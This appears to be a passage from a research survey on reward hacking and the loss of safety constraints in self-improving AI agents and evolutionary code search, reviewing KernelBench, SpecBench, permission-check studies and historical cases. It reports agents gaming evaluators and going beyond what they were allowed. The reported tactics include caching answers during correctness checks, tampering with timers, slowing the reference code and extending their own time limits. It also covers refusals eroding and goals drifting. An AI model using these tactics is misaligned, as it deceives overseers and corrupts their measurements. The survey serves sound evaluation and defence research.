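The new mechanisms came from searches that had far more evaluations than an autoresearch run, or an evaluator that could verify unfamiliar solutions. An agent limited to a few hundred five-minute experiments has good reason to try familiar ideas first. Gains from tuning are the most likely to depend on test conditions, because the best step size or model size changes with the length of training.

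A five-minute limit can therefore select the wrong recipe even when the evaluator works perfectly, which is the same short-horizon bias seen in learned optimizers. Suppose recipe A reaches 0.90 + 0.20/√*x* bits per byte after *x* five-minute periods, and recipe B reaches 0.85 + 0.27/√*x*, where lower is better. After five minutes A is at 1.10 and B is at 1.12, so the loop keeps A. But B would overtake A just before the tenth minute, and after 100 periods B would be at 0.88 and A at 0.92.

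Because the metric is simple, researchers can easily repeat the comparison with new random seeds, longer runs and fresh text. New seeds are especially important if the agent can edit the line that sets the seed. Running the code on another type of processor shows whether the agent improved learning or only fitted more training steps into five minutes on one machine.

An external metric still needs protection from the agent. In autoresearch, the file that the agent edits calls the fixed evaluation code and prints the result, so an edit could make it print a falsely low loss. In *Auto Research with Specialist Agents*, the evaluator reports the scores itself, which prevents this. Even a protected loss measures only how well a model predicts text. Two training scripts could produce models that have the same bits per byte but differ in how readily they follow a harmful request, and the loop would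 rank them equally.

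## Measurements of the gap between score and aim as optimization continues

Researchers check whether a score still reflects the aim by calculating the gap Δ, the visible pass rate minus the held-out pass rate, at several points in a run.

Optimization does harm only if the held-out rate falls. The gap can widen while the work improves, as it can when picking the best of many noisy candidates. For example, if the visible rate rises from 50 to 95 per cent while the held-out rate rises from 45 to 60, the gap grows from 5 points to 35.

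### Kernels and contest programs over 100 steps

*Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, a 2026 workshop paper that Zhao and colleagues reprint with SpecBench, reports such measurements for two kinds of task. On 43 GPU programming problems from KernelBench, the agent saw its kernel's speedup in isolation, and the researchers measured the effect on training whole models, as in the kernel test of AIDE². On ten contest problems from ALE-Bench, the agent saw its score on a few test cases, and the researchers scored its solutions on the full set.

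Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted every task three times in each of five set-ups, one plain and four with self-critique. Each of the 2,385 runs lasted 100 steps. A run counted as reward hacking if the visible score improved and the real one did not. This happened in 73.8 per cent of KernelBench runs and 46.8 per cent of ALE-Bench runs.

The rates are weak evidence of which model is more prone to hacking. In the plain set-up, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest rate on kernels (84.0 per cent) and the lowest on contest problems (33.3 per cent), while GPT-5.1-Codex had the lowest on kernels (70.5 per cent) and the highest on contest problems (55.7 per cent).

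The definition also includes some legitimate improvements, because it has no margin for small effects. If a kernel takes up 1 per cent of a program's training time and the agent makes it twice as fast, training time falls by 0.5 per cent. If repeated timings vary with a standard deviation of 1 per cent, the researchers will measure no gain about three times in ten.

On KernelBench, the share of runs with a visible speedup exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points at step 10 and 57.8 at step 100. The abstract presents these figures as the percentage of reward hacking, but the paper's results section describes them as the difference between two success rates. Kernels that helped only in training therefore cancel out some that helped only in isolation, which may be why the figure at step 100 is lower than the overall hacking rate.

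The researchers suggest that early steps capture most of the real gains and that later search increasingly selects exploits. But the rise in the hacking rate may have a simpler cause. A run cannot count as hacking until it has a visible speedup, and more runs have one by step 100. If 40 per cent of kernels were visibly faster at step 10 and 85 per cent at step 100, and two thirds of them failed in training at both points, the hacking rate would rise from 27 to 57 per cent without the search becoming more prone to exploits. To distinguish these explanations, researchers need the share of visibly faster kernels that fail in training at each step.

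### Self-critique as a remedy

In four of the five set-ups, the model sometimes reviewed the history of its run, including code changes and scores, and judged whether the search was exploiting the test. If it flagged possible exploitation, later prompts included its criticism, but the score that guided the search did not change. The table gives the hacking rate for each set-up.

| When the model reviewed its run | KernelBench | ALE-Bench |
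|---|---|---|
| Never | 78.5% | 44.1% |
| After 10% of steps, at random | 81.6% | 39.8% |
| After 15% of steps, at random | 61.5% | 42.7% |
| After 20% of steps, at random | 79.9% | 53.6% |
| After each improvement in the visible score | 59.1% | 64.8% |

The benefit of about 15 reviews per run on kernels may be partly luck, since it is hard to see why 15 should help when 10 or 20 do not. Reviewing after each visible improvement, a more natural design, gave the lowest rate on kernels but the highest on contest problems, where a few of the ten problems could account for much of the difference. Self-critique may also suit kernels better, because a kernel that works for only one shape of data looks suspicious in the code, while a contest program that happens to fit the visible cases may look like any other.

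### Larger programs in SpecBench

SpecBench extends the method to 30 larger programs, from a JSON parser of about 1,500 lines to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000. The agent receives a written specification and visible tests of single features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, and a held-out test would do both in one query. Zhao and colleagues did about 2,000 runs with the coding agents Codex, Claude Code and OpenCode.

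Nearly all the agents scored close to full marks on the visible tests, so differences in the gap came mainly from the held-out tests. The gap grew with the size of the reference program. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th percentile of the gap, the level that one run in ten exceeds, and found that it rose by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code. The largest gaps were about 21 points on programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those over 25,000.

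The fit has an R² of 0.21, so code size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation. Tasks of different sizes also differ in other ways. Most of the short tasks are in Python, while all the longest are in C or Go. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that exploit rates generally rose with the number of linked steps in a task, with a jump at five steps, the shortest chains that included a step with criteria the agent could not check. Task size may therefore matter partly because larger tasks contain more that an agent cannot verify.

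Even the strongest models had a gap. The effect of the search strategy depended on the agent. Claude Code's gap was 43 to 48 points whether it branched from promising versions, always continued from the latest one, or kept the best version so far. Codex's gap was largest when it kept the best version, and OpenCode's was largest when it branched.

More steps did not reliably close the gap. The typical gap for Codex and Claude Code started smaller than OpenCode's but grew late in the run. The largest gaps persisted throughout and often grew. The search that chose the lookup-table compiler had already found a genuine compiler, which passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the held-out tests. It replaced this working program with the lookup table, which passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the held-out tests.

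Showing the agent more demanding tests had mixed results. When Zhao and colleagues added visible tests that combined features, the gap on an SQL database fell from 35 points to 9. That task has only 11 held-out tests, so the drop amounts to about three tests. On the C compiler, such tests increased the gap by 25 points, and on several other tasks they made little difference.

### Gaming or weak engineering

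The gap also includes cases where agents build each feature honestly but fail to integrate them. Zhao and colleagues argue that a genuine solution would pass both sets of tests because the held-out tests add no requirements.

Zhao and colleagues' inspection of the programs, however, suggests that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, agents had written a separate piece of code for each feature, and the pieces could not share information. One database passed every visible test but only 35 per cent of the held-out ones, because its grouping code could not find columns that its joining code had created. The researchers describe this as a natural result of optimizing for separate features.

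They also tested a C compiler that Claude Opus 4.6 had written under human supervision. It passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the held-out ones. Nearly all the failures were invalid programs that it should have rejected, which its developers' own test suite had not covered. Nobody had tuned this compiler to SpecBench's visible tests, so its gap of 14.5 points cannot come from gaming them.

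Studies that look for exploits directly can give very different rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports a rate of zero for Claude Opus 4.5 in all four of its task families, whereas the workshop study classified 84.0 per cent of the same model's plain KernelBench runs as hacking. The studies differ in both their tasks and what the researchers counted. *Chasing the Public Score* (2026) also defines exploitation narrowly. Its coding agents repeatedly improve a prediction program, and exploitation means using the visible answers as a shortcut instead of improving the model.

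A useful control would have the same model write each program from the specification alone. The gap in that condition would show how much harder the held-out tests are. Any additional gap in the normal condition would be better evidence that the visible tests had distorted the work. SpecBench's reference programs cannot serve as this control because they pass every test by design.

### Measurements by other groups

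The workshop study, SpecBench and AIDE² all come from Weco AI, which develops research agents, and four researchers worked on all three. The studies share a basic design, so a weakness in it would affect them all.

The largest independent measurement is from the company Mercor. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models long engineering tasks, such as designing an aircraft or speeding up a database. On 21 tasks, the same formula could score the final work on both the provided cases and hidden ones. On a scale from 0 for the starting solution to 100 for an estimated ceiling, scores averaged 18 points higher on the provided cases than on the hidden ones. The gap was 12 points without two tasks that deliberately tested transfer to new machines or regions.

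Little of this gap came from gaming. Language models reviewed all 2,912 runs in the benchmark, and people checked the findings. They identified attempted exploits in 1.3 per cent of runs. Cole and colleagues also warn that a raw gap is not evidence of overfitting, because the hidden cases may be harder. For one task, designing concrete buildings, they compared the agents' gap with the gap for the best-known designs on the same cases. The agents' gap was 0.107 larger on a reward scale from 0 to 1, and about half of this difference was related to building size.

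Six models each worked under eight time limits, from 1/128 of the full time to all of it, and all six got higher hidden scores with more time. Picking the best of eight attempts by visible score raised the hidden score by 6.4 points over a random pick, about half of what perfect selection would have gained.

When Cole and colleagues gave finished runs on two tasks another hour, telling agents to validate every change against the provided cases did not improve their hidden scores. A likely reason is that further rounds cannot correct a fault that no visible test reveals. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), one model's code passed all the visible tests in 55 cases, so the model made no revisions, but five of those programs failed hidden tests.

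In some other studies, the real measure did stall or fall. Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues (2026), in *AIRA2*, ran a research agent on 30 data-science competitions for up to 72 hours. When the agent scored its own solutions on data splits of its choice, its average percentile was 56.8 after 24 hours and 56.3 after 72. When a separate program scored every solution on the same hidden data, the average rose from 71.8 to 76.0 over the same period. They attribute the stall to noisy evaluation rather than memorized data, because choosing the final solution on the data that guided the search worked almost as well as choosing it on untouched data. But their protocol also prevented agents from misreporting scores, so the comparison does not separate the effects of noise and gaming.

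*A-Evolve-Training* (2026) describes a similar stall in a system that trains a language model. Later rounds set records on the internal metric without improving the external result, and the system then began to look for changes that might lower the metric but improve the external result. In protein design, *Janus* (2026) reports that measured fluorescence fell to about 2.9 while the predicted score rose to about 5.6, as a search moved away from the proteins used to train its scoring model. This is an example of the extremal form of Goodhart's law.

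Search systems can produce different results even on the same problem. Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, rescored runs on ALE-Bench problems with private tests. Two of four systems overfitted on at least 30 per cent of their problems. On one contest problem, OpenEvolve gained 1,606 rating points on the private tests, while ShinkaEvolve lost 1,610 despite a better public score.

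### Why hacking rose in one study and fell in another

The workshop study's rising figures and the falling rate along AIDE²'s lineage both concern GPU kernels, but they measure different things.

| | Workshop study | AIDE² |
|---|---|---|
| What changed between measurements | The kernel, as one agent kept working on it | The agent that writes the kernels |
| What selected the surviving version | The kernel's visible speedup | The agent's grade on private data from other tasks |
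| Steps spent on each kernel | 10 to 100 | 20 |
| What counted as hacking | Any visible speedup with no gain in training | A visible speedup above 2% that mostly disappeared in training, or a crash |
| Result | Difference in success rates rose from 26.4 to 57.8 points | Hacking rate fell from 55% to 32% |

Both results can be true, since a later AIDE² agent may hack less than an earlier one after 20 steps and still hack more after 100 steps than after 20. The kernel test could not show such a rise because every agent stopped at the same point. The levels of hacking in the two studies can't be compared, because the studies used different models and definitions.

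The hidden grade is a plausible reason for the fall, but Srikanth and colleagues did not run a comparison loop that selected agents on public scores, so better engineering, the added reminder or chance could also explain it.

Which parts of a system can be edited may matter as much as which signal is optimized. In *Evolving Semantic Indexes for Generative Retrieval* (2026), a language model rewrote parts of a document-search system, with a 1-million-parameter model as a proxy for the intended 1-billion-parameter model. The small model was a useful guide when the language model could edit only how the system indexed documents. When it could also edit the training objective, all five resulting programs improved the proxy score but found fewer relevant documents with the large model than the original system did. Five programs are too few to estimate how often this happens. AIDE²'s rewrites changed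 how an agent searches and what it remembers, not its kernels' objective, so its falling rate is weak evidence about loops that can rewrite their own objectives.

Researchers could compare the two trends directly by running the first and last AIDE² agents on the same kernels for 10, 20, 50 and 100 steps, using the same definition of hacking throughout. To test the effect of the hidden grade, they would also have to repeat the outer loop with public scores as the grade and compare the resulting agents.

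## Controlled tests of whether safety constraints survive repeated rewriting

When no score covers a safety rule, such as the bug-repair agent's rule about customers' files, researchers have to test the rule itself after each rewrite to find out whether it has been lost. In *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, Zhang and colleagues (a different group from the one behind the Darwin Gödel Machine) did this with programs that need permission before they act.

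### A saved permission that went out of date

The programs do four kinds of tasks: returning data to a logged-in session, writing files inside an authorized folder, using a tool under a limited approval, and acting on a user's consent. Each test mixes requests with events that change the permissions, such as a revocation. The test environment keeps its own record of every protected action, so a program can't hide an unauthorized one. A program must also complete the permitted requests, so it can't pass by refusing everything.

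In each generation, a language model writes two new versions of the program. The original version, the founder, is correct but inefficient because it asks the service for permission before every action. The model is usually told to make the program more efficient without breaking any of the rules. In one set of experiments, a full permission check uses 12 units, checking the permission's version number uses 1, and the action itself uses 1. For ten permitted requests in a row, a founder that does one full check per request uses 10 × 13 = 130 units. A program that saves the first answer and then checks only the version number uses 14 units for the first request and 2 for each of the other nine, for a total of 32.

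The table compares the two programs. Each of the last two situations follows directly from the second.

| Situation | Version number | Founder | Program with a saved answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First request | 1 | Checks and acts | Checks, saves the answer and acts |
| Second request, nothing has changed | 1 | Checks and acts | Acts on the saved answer |
| Someone has revoked the agent's own permission | 2 | Checks and refuses | Checks again and refuses |
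| Someone has revoked a grant that the permission depends on | 1 | Checks and refuses | Acts without permission |

The last situation became possible only when the service introduced delegated permission, after the program had passed every test.

Zhang and colleagues ran 72 histories with three editors and introduced a rule of this kind after four generations of full testing. All 72 founding programs still worked, but 22 of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had edited became unsafe. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs stayed safe but tended to miss permitted work. Qwen3 Coder's programs all stayed correct, perhaps because it takes fewer shortcuts. On the consent task in a separate experiment, Qwen3 Coder's correct programs cut costs by 25 per cent, compared with 76 per cent for the other two editors.

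### Old scores and refreshed scores

These failures were easy to repair. When the editor kept revising the current program using the updated tests, no sequence of rewrites ended with an unsafe program. The failures lasted only in systems that chose programs from an archive based on their stored scores.

Zhang and colleagues studied this in existing search software by connecting their tasks to OpenEvolve, an open-source system for evolving programs, and to the Darwin Gödel Machine's code for choosing parents and updating its archive. Stored scores kept 22 unsafe programs in use across 48 histories from this study. In one history, a program from the third edit had a stored score of 0.108, although it would have scored zero on the current tests. After 100 edits, the ranking still returned this faulty program, even though the archive contained correct programs from the ninth and thirteenth edits.

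A score refresh reruns every archived program on the current tests and replaces its score and feedback. The researchers split each history into two branches at the twentieth edit, refreshed the scores in one, and continued both to the sixtieth edit.

| Result in 48 histories | Stored scores | Refreshed scores |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe on the original types of test | 22 | 0 |
| Fully correct on the original types of test | 7 | 48 |
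| Unsafe on independent tests | 25 | 3 |
| Fully correct on independent tests | 6 | 43 |

In the history described above, the refresh put the program from the thirteenth edit into use before the editor had written anything new.

The independent tests combine events in ways that the original types do not, for instance by interleaving requests that depend on different permissions. One program that failed these tests saved a separate answer for each request but only one version number for all of them. After the permissions changed, a new check for request A updated the shared number, which made the old answer for request B look current. A refresh can't catch such a fault unless someone has written a test for it.

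In the 72 histories, Zhang and colleagues also varied whether the version to be edited next, the running version, or both had to pass the current tests.

| Choice that must pass the current tests | Unsafe at the end, original types | Unsafe at the end, independent tests |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22 | 23 |
| The parent only | 22 | 23 |
| The running program only | 0 | 2 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The systems that differed only in the test used to choose which program to run had identical parents and proposals at the first selection after the rule change. The immediate improvement therefore came from the choice of program to run.

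The problem also appeared with Casbin, a real permission engine, where 12 of 24 histories ended up unsafe with stored scores. Those failures occurred with Sonnet 4.5 as the editor, so the previous study's results do not show which models edit more safely in general.

### When every replacement fails

An unsafe program can also stay in use when no rule has changed. Under a common rule for choosing which program to keep, the current program stays if neither it nor any proposed replacement passes the tests, so the system keeps running a program it has detected as unsafe.

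Zhang and colleagues compared this rule with one that falls back to the founder, giving both rules the same 42 failed programs, proposed replacements and test results. Every replacement failed in six cases with GPT-5.6 Sol as the editor and in eight with Sonnet 4.5. In all of these cases, the keep rule left an unsafe program in place and the fallback restored a safe one. The rules guaranteed this result because the founder was known to be correct.

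How often a system gets stuck depends heavily on the editor. In 198 longer histories, the running program was unsafe in 346 generations after full testing began, and each time its code was unchanged from the generation before. Qwen3 Coder was the editor in 345 of these generations. All 346 trace back to nine starting programs, so a few faults lasted a long time.

Recovery also depends on which code is edited. Starting from the same 42 failed programs, three weaker editors left 14 unsafe after six generations when they edited the failed code, and one when they edited the founder. The founder already obeyed the rules, so editors only had to avoid breaking it. Stronger editors could gain almost nothing from editing the founder instead, since GPT-5.6 Sol left no programs unsafe when working from the failed code and Sonnet 4.5 left one.

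The largest experiment compared several safeguards in 288 matched histories, each starting from a correct program and lasting 12 generations. In the first two conditions below, the system ran only half the tests in the first three generations.

| Condition | Unsafe at the end | Fully correct | Average cost saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edit the current program | 65 | 193 | 60.9% |
| Edit the founder every time | 10 | 269 | 47.9% |
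| Block unauthorized actions as they happen | 0 | 253 | 47.9% |
| Roll back to an earlier version that passes current checks | 0 | 288 | 43.5% |
| Run all the tests from the start | 0 | 288 | 43.4% |

The 60.9 per cent overstates the cost of safety because it includes savings from programs that skipped necessary checks or failed to do permitted work. Consent tasks accounted for 48 of the 65 unsafe programs. On those tasks, 60 of the 61 changes from a safe program to an unsafe one also lowered the cost, so selecting for low cost favoured the loss of checks, much as selection in STOP favoured ignoring budget limits. Cost was not the only cause, since 43 of 288 programs still ended up unsafe when the instruction was to make the code clearer and easier to maintain.

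A rollback works only if the system checks the old version again. For each of the 72 histories with a rule change, the researchers took the latest version that had passed all the old tests. Under the new rule, 20 of these versions were unsafe and 15 had other faults. In another experiment, a new rule made every stored version wrong, including the founder, so the only safe option was to pause. The editor found a correct program within one generation in 23 of 24 histories and within two generations in the other.

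### Safety losses in weights, memory, workflow and tools

Shao and colleagues tested models and agents before and after the systems improved at ordinary tasks. Their tests covered a wider range of changes than the authorization study, which did not retrain any models.

| What changed | System | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute Zero, a coding model with 7 billion parameters | Malicious-code requests refused | 31.3% | 0.6% |
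| Weights | SEAgent, which operates a computer | Unsafe actions completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory | SE-Agent, a coding agent | Malicious-code requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Workflow | AFlow, which rearranges calls to a model | Malicious-code requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |

In Absolute Zero, a model sets itself coding problems and learns from solving them. Shao and colleagues found nothing harmful in the problems or solutions, but the coding model's rate of safe answers on a general safety test fell from 70.5 to 63.5 per cent. When they instead trained the original model to imitate the correct solutions, the rate fell further, to 52.25 per cent. They suggest that the pressure to do well on the task weakens safety training, whatever the data contain. In a related model, the rate fell from 64.0 to 59.5 per cent, and extra training on safe examples raised it only to 62.75 per cent.

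The fall in refusals overstates how much more harm the agent with memory would do. The share of attacks that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent, and the agent neither refused nor successfully carried out another quarter of requests. A note telling the agent to treat its memories as reference material raised refusals to 66.9 per cent without lowering its score on 50 coding tasks. The experiment compared the agent with one that had no memory, so the fall in refusals might be an effect of any long passage of coding advice in the prompt, even one written by a person. A control with such advice would test this.

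An agent's memory can also change its behaviour suddenly. In a simulated customer-service job, an agent stayed safe until about the sixtieth round. It then granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and began to treat refunds as a way to earn high ratings.

AFlow's final workflow has the model attempt each coding task three times and then pick one of the answers. This may explain most of the fall in refusals. If each attempt has an independent 36.3 per cent chance of refusal, and the system picks code whenever any attempt produces it, the workflow would refuse 0.363³, or 4.8 per cent, of requests, compared with the measured 5.6 per cent. Attempts at the same request are not really independent, but the calculation shows that a workflow can lose most of its refusals even if the model's refusal rate on a single attempt stays the same. Accuracy on ordinary coding tasks rose from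 81.6 to 93.3 per cent, so a loop that measured only accuracy would have kept the change.

The study has no comparable before-and-after measurement for tools, so its results show that agents and models handled security risks poorly, but not whether repeated self-improvement makes this worse. Agents built on eight models each made a tool for one task and then faced a similar task with a security risk. On average, they handled the second task unsafely in 65.5 per cent of cases. Another test asked six models to turn external software containing hidden malicious code into a tool. The most cautious model refused 7.3 per cent of the time, rising to 69.0 per cent when it was told to assess the software's safety first.

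### What a drift index can detect

The SAHOO system of Sahoo and colleagues is meant to warn of such changes without a separate test for each rule. Its Goal Drift Index compares a model's current answers with its first ones:

GDI = 0.38*S* + 0.29*D* + 0.21*F* + 0.12*W*

*S* measures the change in meaning, and *D* measures the shift in the overall distribution of recent answers. *F* measures changes in format, such as length and the presence of code blocks, and *W* measures changes in word frequency. To compute *S*, the system turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. *S* is (1 − *c*)/2, where *c* is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings, so identical embeddings give 0 and unrelated ones give about 0.5.

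The experiment used Qwen3-8B on 189 tasks in coding, mathematics and truthful question answering. Feedback on each of the model's answers went into a new prompt, for up to 20 cycles. This loop changed neither the model's weights nor any code around it. It was designed to stop if the index passed 0.44, a threshold the researchers had set using 18 calibration tasks. The index averaged between 0.32 and 0.35 on each type of task, while quality scores rose by 18 per cent in coding, 17 per cent in mathematics and 4 per cent in truthfulness.

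The index can detect a change of topic, vocabulary or layout, but it is poorly suited to detecting small edits that reverse a rule. If an answer has 100 different words and the model deletes "not", *W* is only about 0.005 and adds 0.0006 to the index. The embedding may also change little. By contrast, an answer that doubles in length gets the maximum value for the length feature of *F*, even if the longer answer is better.

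The results on truthfulness show the same weakness. Answers broke explicit constraints 170 times, and more than half of these violations were fabrications, yet the average index stayed below the threshold. A separate check of each constraint found the violations. The index would also have missed the saved-permission failure, because the program's behavior had not changed.

Sahoo and colleagues did not run the loop without their safeguards, so it is unclear whether the safeguards kept drift low. In describing when the runs settled, they also give 173 of 189 tasks as both 27.5 and 91.5 per cent; the correct figure is 91.5.

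### Drift inherited through a conversation

An agent can take on another agent's drift without any rewriting. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, tested this in a simulated investment fund. The instructions told a model to maximize profit, while messages from stakeholders urged it to favour companies with low emissions. The researchers measured drift at each step as

0.5 − 0.5 × (*A* − *B*)/*T*

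where *A* is the money in investments that fit the assigned goal, *B* is the money in those that conflict with it, and *T* is the total budget. A fund with 70 per cent in the first group and 30 per cent in the second scores 0.3.

Over 30 steps, GPT-4o-mini drifted, while seven newer models from 2025 hardly drifted. The researchers then had the newer models take over from GPT-4o-mini after those steps, with its full record in their context. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. In a harder version, where the goal was supposed to change after 32 steps, only GPT-5.1 consistently recovered within ten steps of taking over. Most of the others put new money into the right companies but failed to sell the old investments. They may have understood the goal and carried it out badly, which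 the drift score can't distinguish from pursuing another goal.

A model's own record can also keep it following an old goal. When Menon and colleagues reversed the goal in the instructions halfway through, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept following the original goal, while the version of Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering usually switched to the new one.

The effect was weaker in a simulated emergency room, where only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after taking over from GPT-4o-mini under pressure. The assigned goal was to put insured patients first, and the pressure was to treat the sickest first. A high drift score here means the model disobeyed its instructions, which is not necessarily harmful.

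None of these models changed its weights, code or standing instructions, so they drifted without modifying themselves. Starting again with an empty context would remove the inherited record. But in a self-improving system, a meta agent might save such a record to memory or turn it into advice for later versions, and the drift would then outlast the conversation. Menon and colleagues did not test whether this happens.

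### Causes in artificial tasks

The strongest causal evidence in this group comes from the matched comparisons of archives, fallback rules and starting code, where researchers changed one decision at a time. They show that how a system chooses what to run can keep a known failure in use even when a correct program is available. Some models also clearly drifted because they took over a drifting agent's record. The before-and-after tests of memory and workflow show that adding these components changed behaviour, but they don't separate the effect of repeated improvement from that of extra text or attempts.

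The authorization tasks were favourable to the safeguards because each history began with a correct program, people supplied the rules, and the tests correctly judged every case they covered. Zhang and colleagues found no clear increase in unsafe behaviour in less artificial tasks. They let models revise how customer-service agents for an airline and a shop selected their conversation history, then tested whether the agents would act after a customer had withdrawn consent. Over six generations of edits for efficiency, proposals to act without consent went from 16 of 168 to 14 of 168. The test used only seven conversations, so it could easily have missed a modest effect.

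The editor also stayed fixed and could not change the tests or the rule that decides what runs. A hyperagent that can rewrite its own meta agent might change how it repairs faults, for better or worse. If the selection rule were also editable, an editor optimizing for lower cost might remove the safeguards. When each new version handles only one batch of work, validation costs more than the edits save. At 100 batches per version, rollback cuts the total cost by about 35 per cent, even with validation included. Researchers could let the system edit the validation step, include validation in the system's total cost, and count how often the step survives at each number of batches per version.

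## Case reports of gamed evaluators and sandboxes

Outside controlled studies, engineers discovered most known cases of gaming by accident, when they noticed an impossible score, an outage or an odd line in a log. Very few of these cases involve a system that was rewriting itself.

### Programs that edited their own rules or experiments

Around 1980, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat developed Eurisko, a program that explored subjects such as mathematics and fleet design for a war game. It used heuristics, rules of thumb for what to try next, and some heuristics could edit others. Each had a "worth" that rose when the heuristic helped discover something valuable. A higher worth gave a heuristic more influence over what the program did next.

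In *EURISKO* (1983), Lenat describes a new heuristic whose worth soon rose almost to the maximum, although nobody could see what it contributed. He and his colleagues watched it run and found that whenever another rule made a valuable discovery, the heuristic added its own name to the list of discoverers. Blocking this one heuristic would not have been enough, because the rules could also edit any safeguard written in the same code. Lenat therefore put a small core of the program where the rules could not edit it. Another heuristic classed all machine-made heuristics as bad and called for their removal. The problem ended because that heuristic happened to be among the first that Eurisko deleted.

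*The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a Sakana AI system in which a language model proposes machine-learning experiments, edits the code that runs them and writes up the results. When an experiment exceeded its time limit, the model sometimes edited the code to extend the limit instead of speeding up the experiment. In one run, the script kept launching new copies of itself until a person stopped it. In another, the script saved a copy of the network after every training update and filled nearly a terabyte of disk space. The researchers recommended running such systems in containers with limited storage and internet access.

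Only the extended time limit resembles gaming, since the runaway copies and the full disk did not benefit the system. Because the model was editing its experiments rather than the agent that ran them, the case is further from self-improvement than Eurisko or node 114 of the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose code relabelled the log that a detector relied on.

### Evolved programs and a speed-up that disappeared

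A search can find such loopholes without a language model. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), by Lehman, Clune and colleagues, collects first-hand stories from researchers who evolve programs by mutation and selection. One software-repair system compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. Programs across the population suddenly received perfect scores, though they were still broken. One program had deleted the answer files, and the evaluator gave full marks whenever it had nothing to compare. In another experiment, the tests for a sorting program checked only that the output was in order, so a program could pass by returning an empty list.

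After a gamed test is repaired, programs can evolve a new way to pass it, as the biologist and computer scientist Charles Ofria found. He was studying small programs that copy themselves and wanted to remove every mutation that made them copy faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and deleted it if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the surviving programs had evolved to stop copying when they received the test's inputs. Ofria then made those inputs match those in the main environment. Programs evolved that sped up only at random times, so some of them still passed.

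In February 2025 Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which combined language models with evolutionary search to write GPU kernels, and reported speed-ups of 10 to 100 times over standard code. Outside programmers soon reran the published kernels and found that one Sakana had listed as about 150 times as fast as the reference was about three times slower. The system had found a flaw in how the evaluator handled memory, which let some kernels avoid the correctness check. Sakana acknowledged the error, strengthened the evaluator and revised its claims.

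### Rates on kernel and research tasks

A hundredfold gain on well-optimized code should have raised suspicion, but the AI CUDA Engineer's evaluator had no limit on what counted as plausible. A later benchmark from the chip maker NVIDIA does. Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026), in *SOL-ExecBench*, estimate the shortest time in which the hardware could do each job, *T*_SOL, and score a kernel that takes time *T*_k as

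*S* = (*T*_b − *T*_SOL)/[(*T*_k − *T*_SOL) + (*T*_b − *T*_SOL)]

where *T*_b is the time of a good existing kernel. If the limit is 50 microseconds and the existing kernel takes 100, a new kernel scores 0.5 at 100 microseconds and 1 at 50. A measured time of 10 would beat the limit, so it prompts an inspection for reward hacking and for mistakes in the limit itself.

Lin and colleagues ran groups of agents in rounds to produce the existing kernels, and each group could build on kernels accepted in earlier rounds. They flagged 14.5 per cent of submissions for reward hacking. Some kernels ran computations that the timer could not measure. Others stored an answer during the correctness check and returned it during timing, or interfered with the timer. The evaluator now supplies fresh inputs for every run and checks that its timing functions are unchanged. A language model also reads each submission,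 and people review any kernel that would become a new baseline.

These defences also exclude some honest work, because the evaluator bans a way of running tasks in parallel that legitimate kernels also use. The definition of a hack isn't always obvious either. Lower numerical precision makes a kernel faster, and Lin and colleagues count it as cheating only on problems that need full precision. The 14.5 per cent is a share of submissions, and an agent can submit many times, so it doesn't show how many agents hacked.

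METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 hacked the scorer in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks such as speeding up a training script. On HCAST, a larger set of mostly software tasks, o3 did so in 8 of 1,087 runs. METR attributed part of the difference to agents being able to see the whole scoring function on RE-Bench. On one RE-Bench task, every run contained a hack. METR counted hacked runs as failures when it assessed o3's abilities.

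More recently, URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026), a summary of a METR report, states that at least 16 per cent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more involved cheating. The share among all runs is probably lower, because cheating helps a run to succeed. For example, if every cheating run and half of the honest runs succeeded, a 16 per cent share of successes would mean that about 9 per cent of all runs involved cheating.

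Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, measured how vulnerable evaluators are, not how often agents cheat unprompted. They told three leading models to pass 1,968 tasks from five benchmarks by any shortcut, but did not show them the evaluators' code. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16 per cent. A language model decided which passing runs were hacks, and the researchers found no false positives in the first 49 tasks they checked by hand.

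To repair the evaluators, Zhong and colleagues used one agent to attack them and another to patch the holes. They then used a third agent or a reference solution to check that legitimate work still passed. The attacking agent could read the evaluator's code. In one case, the evaluator calculated speed-up by dividing the reference's time by the kernel's time, so the agent slowed the reference and got a reported speed-up of 93,862 times. KernelBench's tasks share one evaluator, so a single patch protects them all. On that benchmark, the repairs cut the success rate of publicly known exploits from 62 per cent to zero, though they also blocked one legitimate way of loading code. On Terminal Bench, which is more varied, the rate fell only from 50 to 39 per cent.

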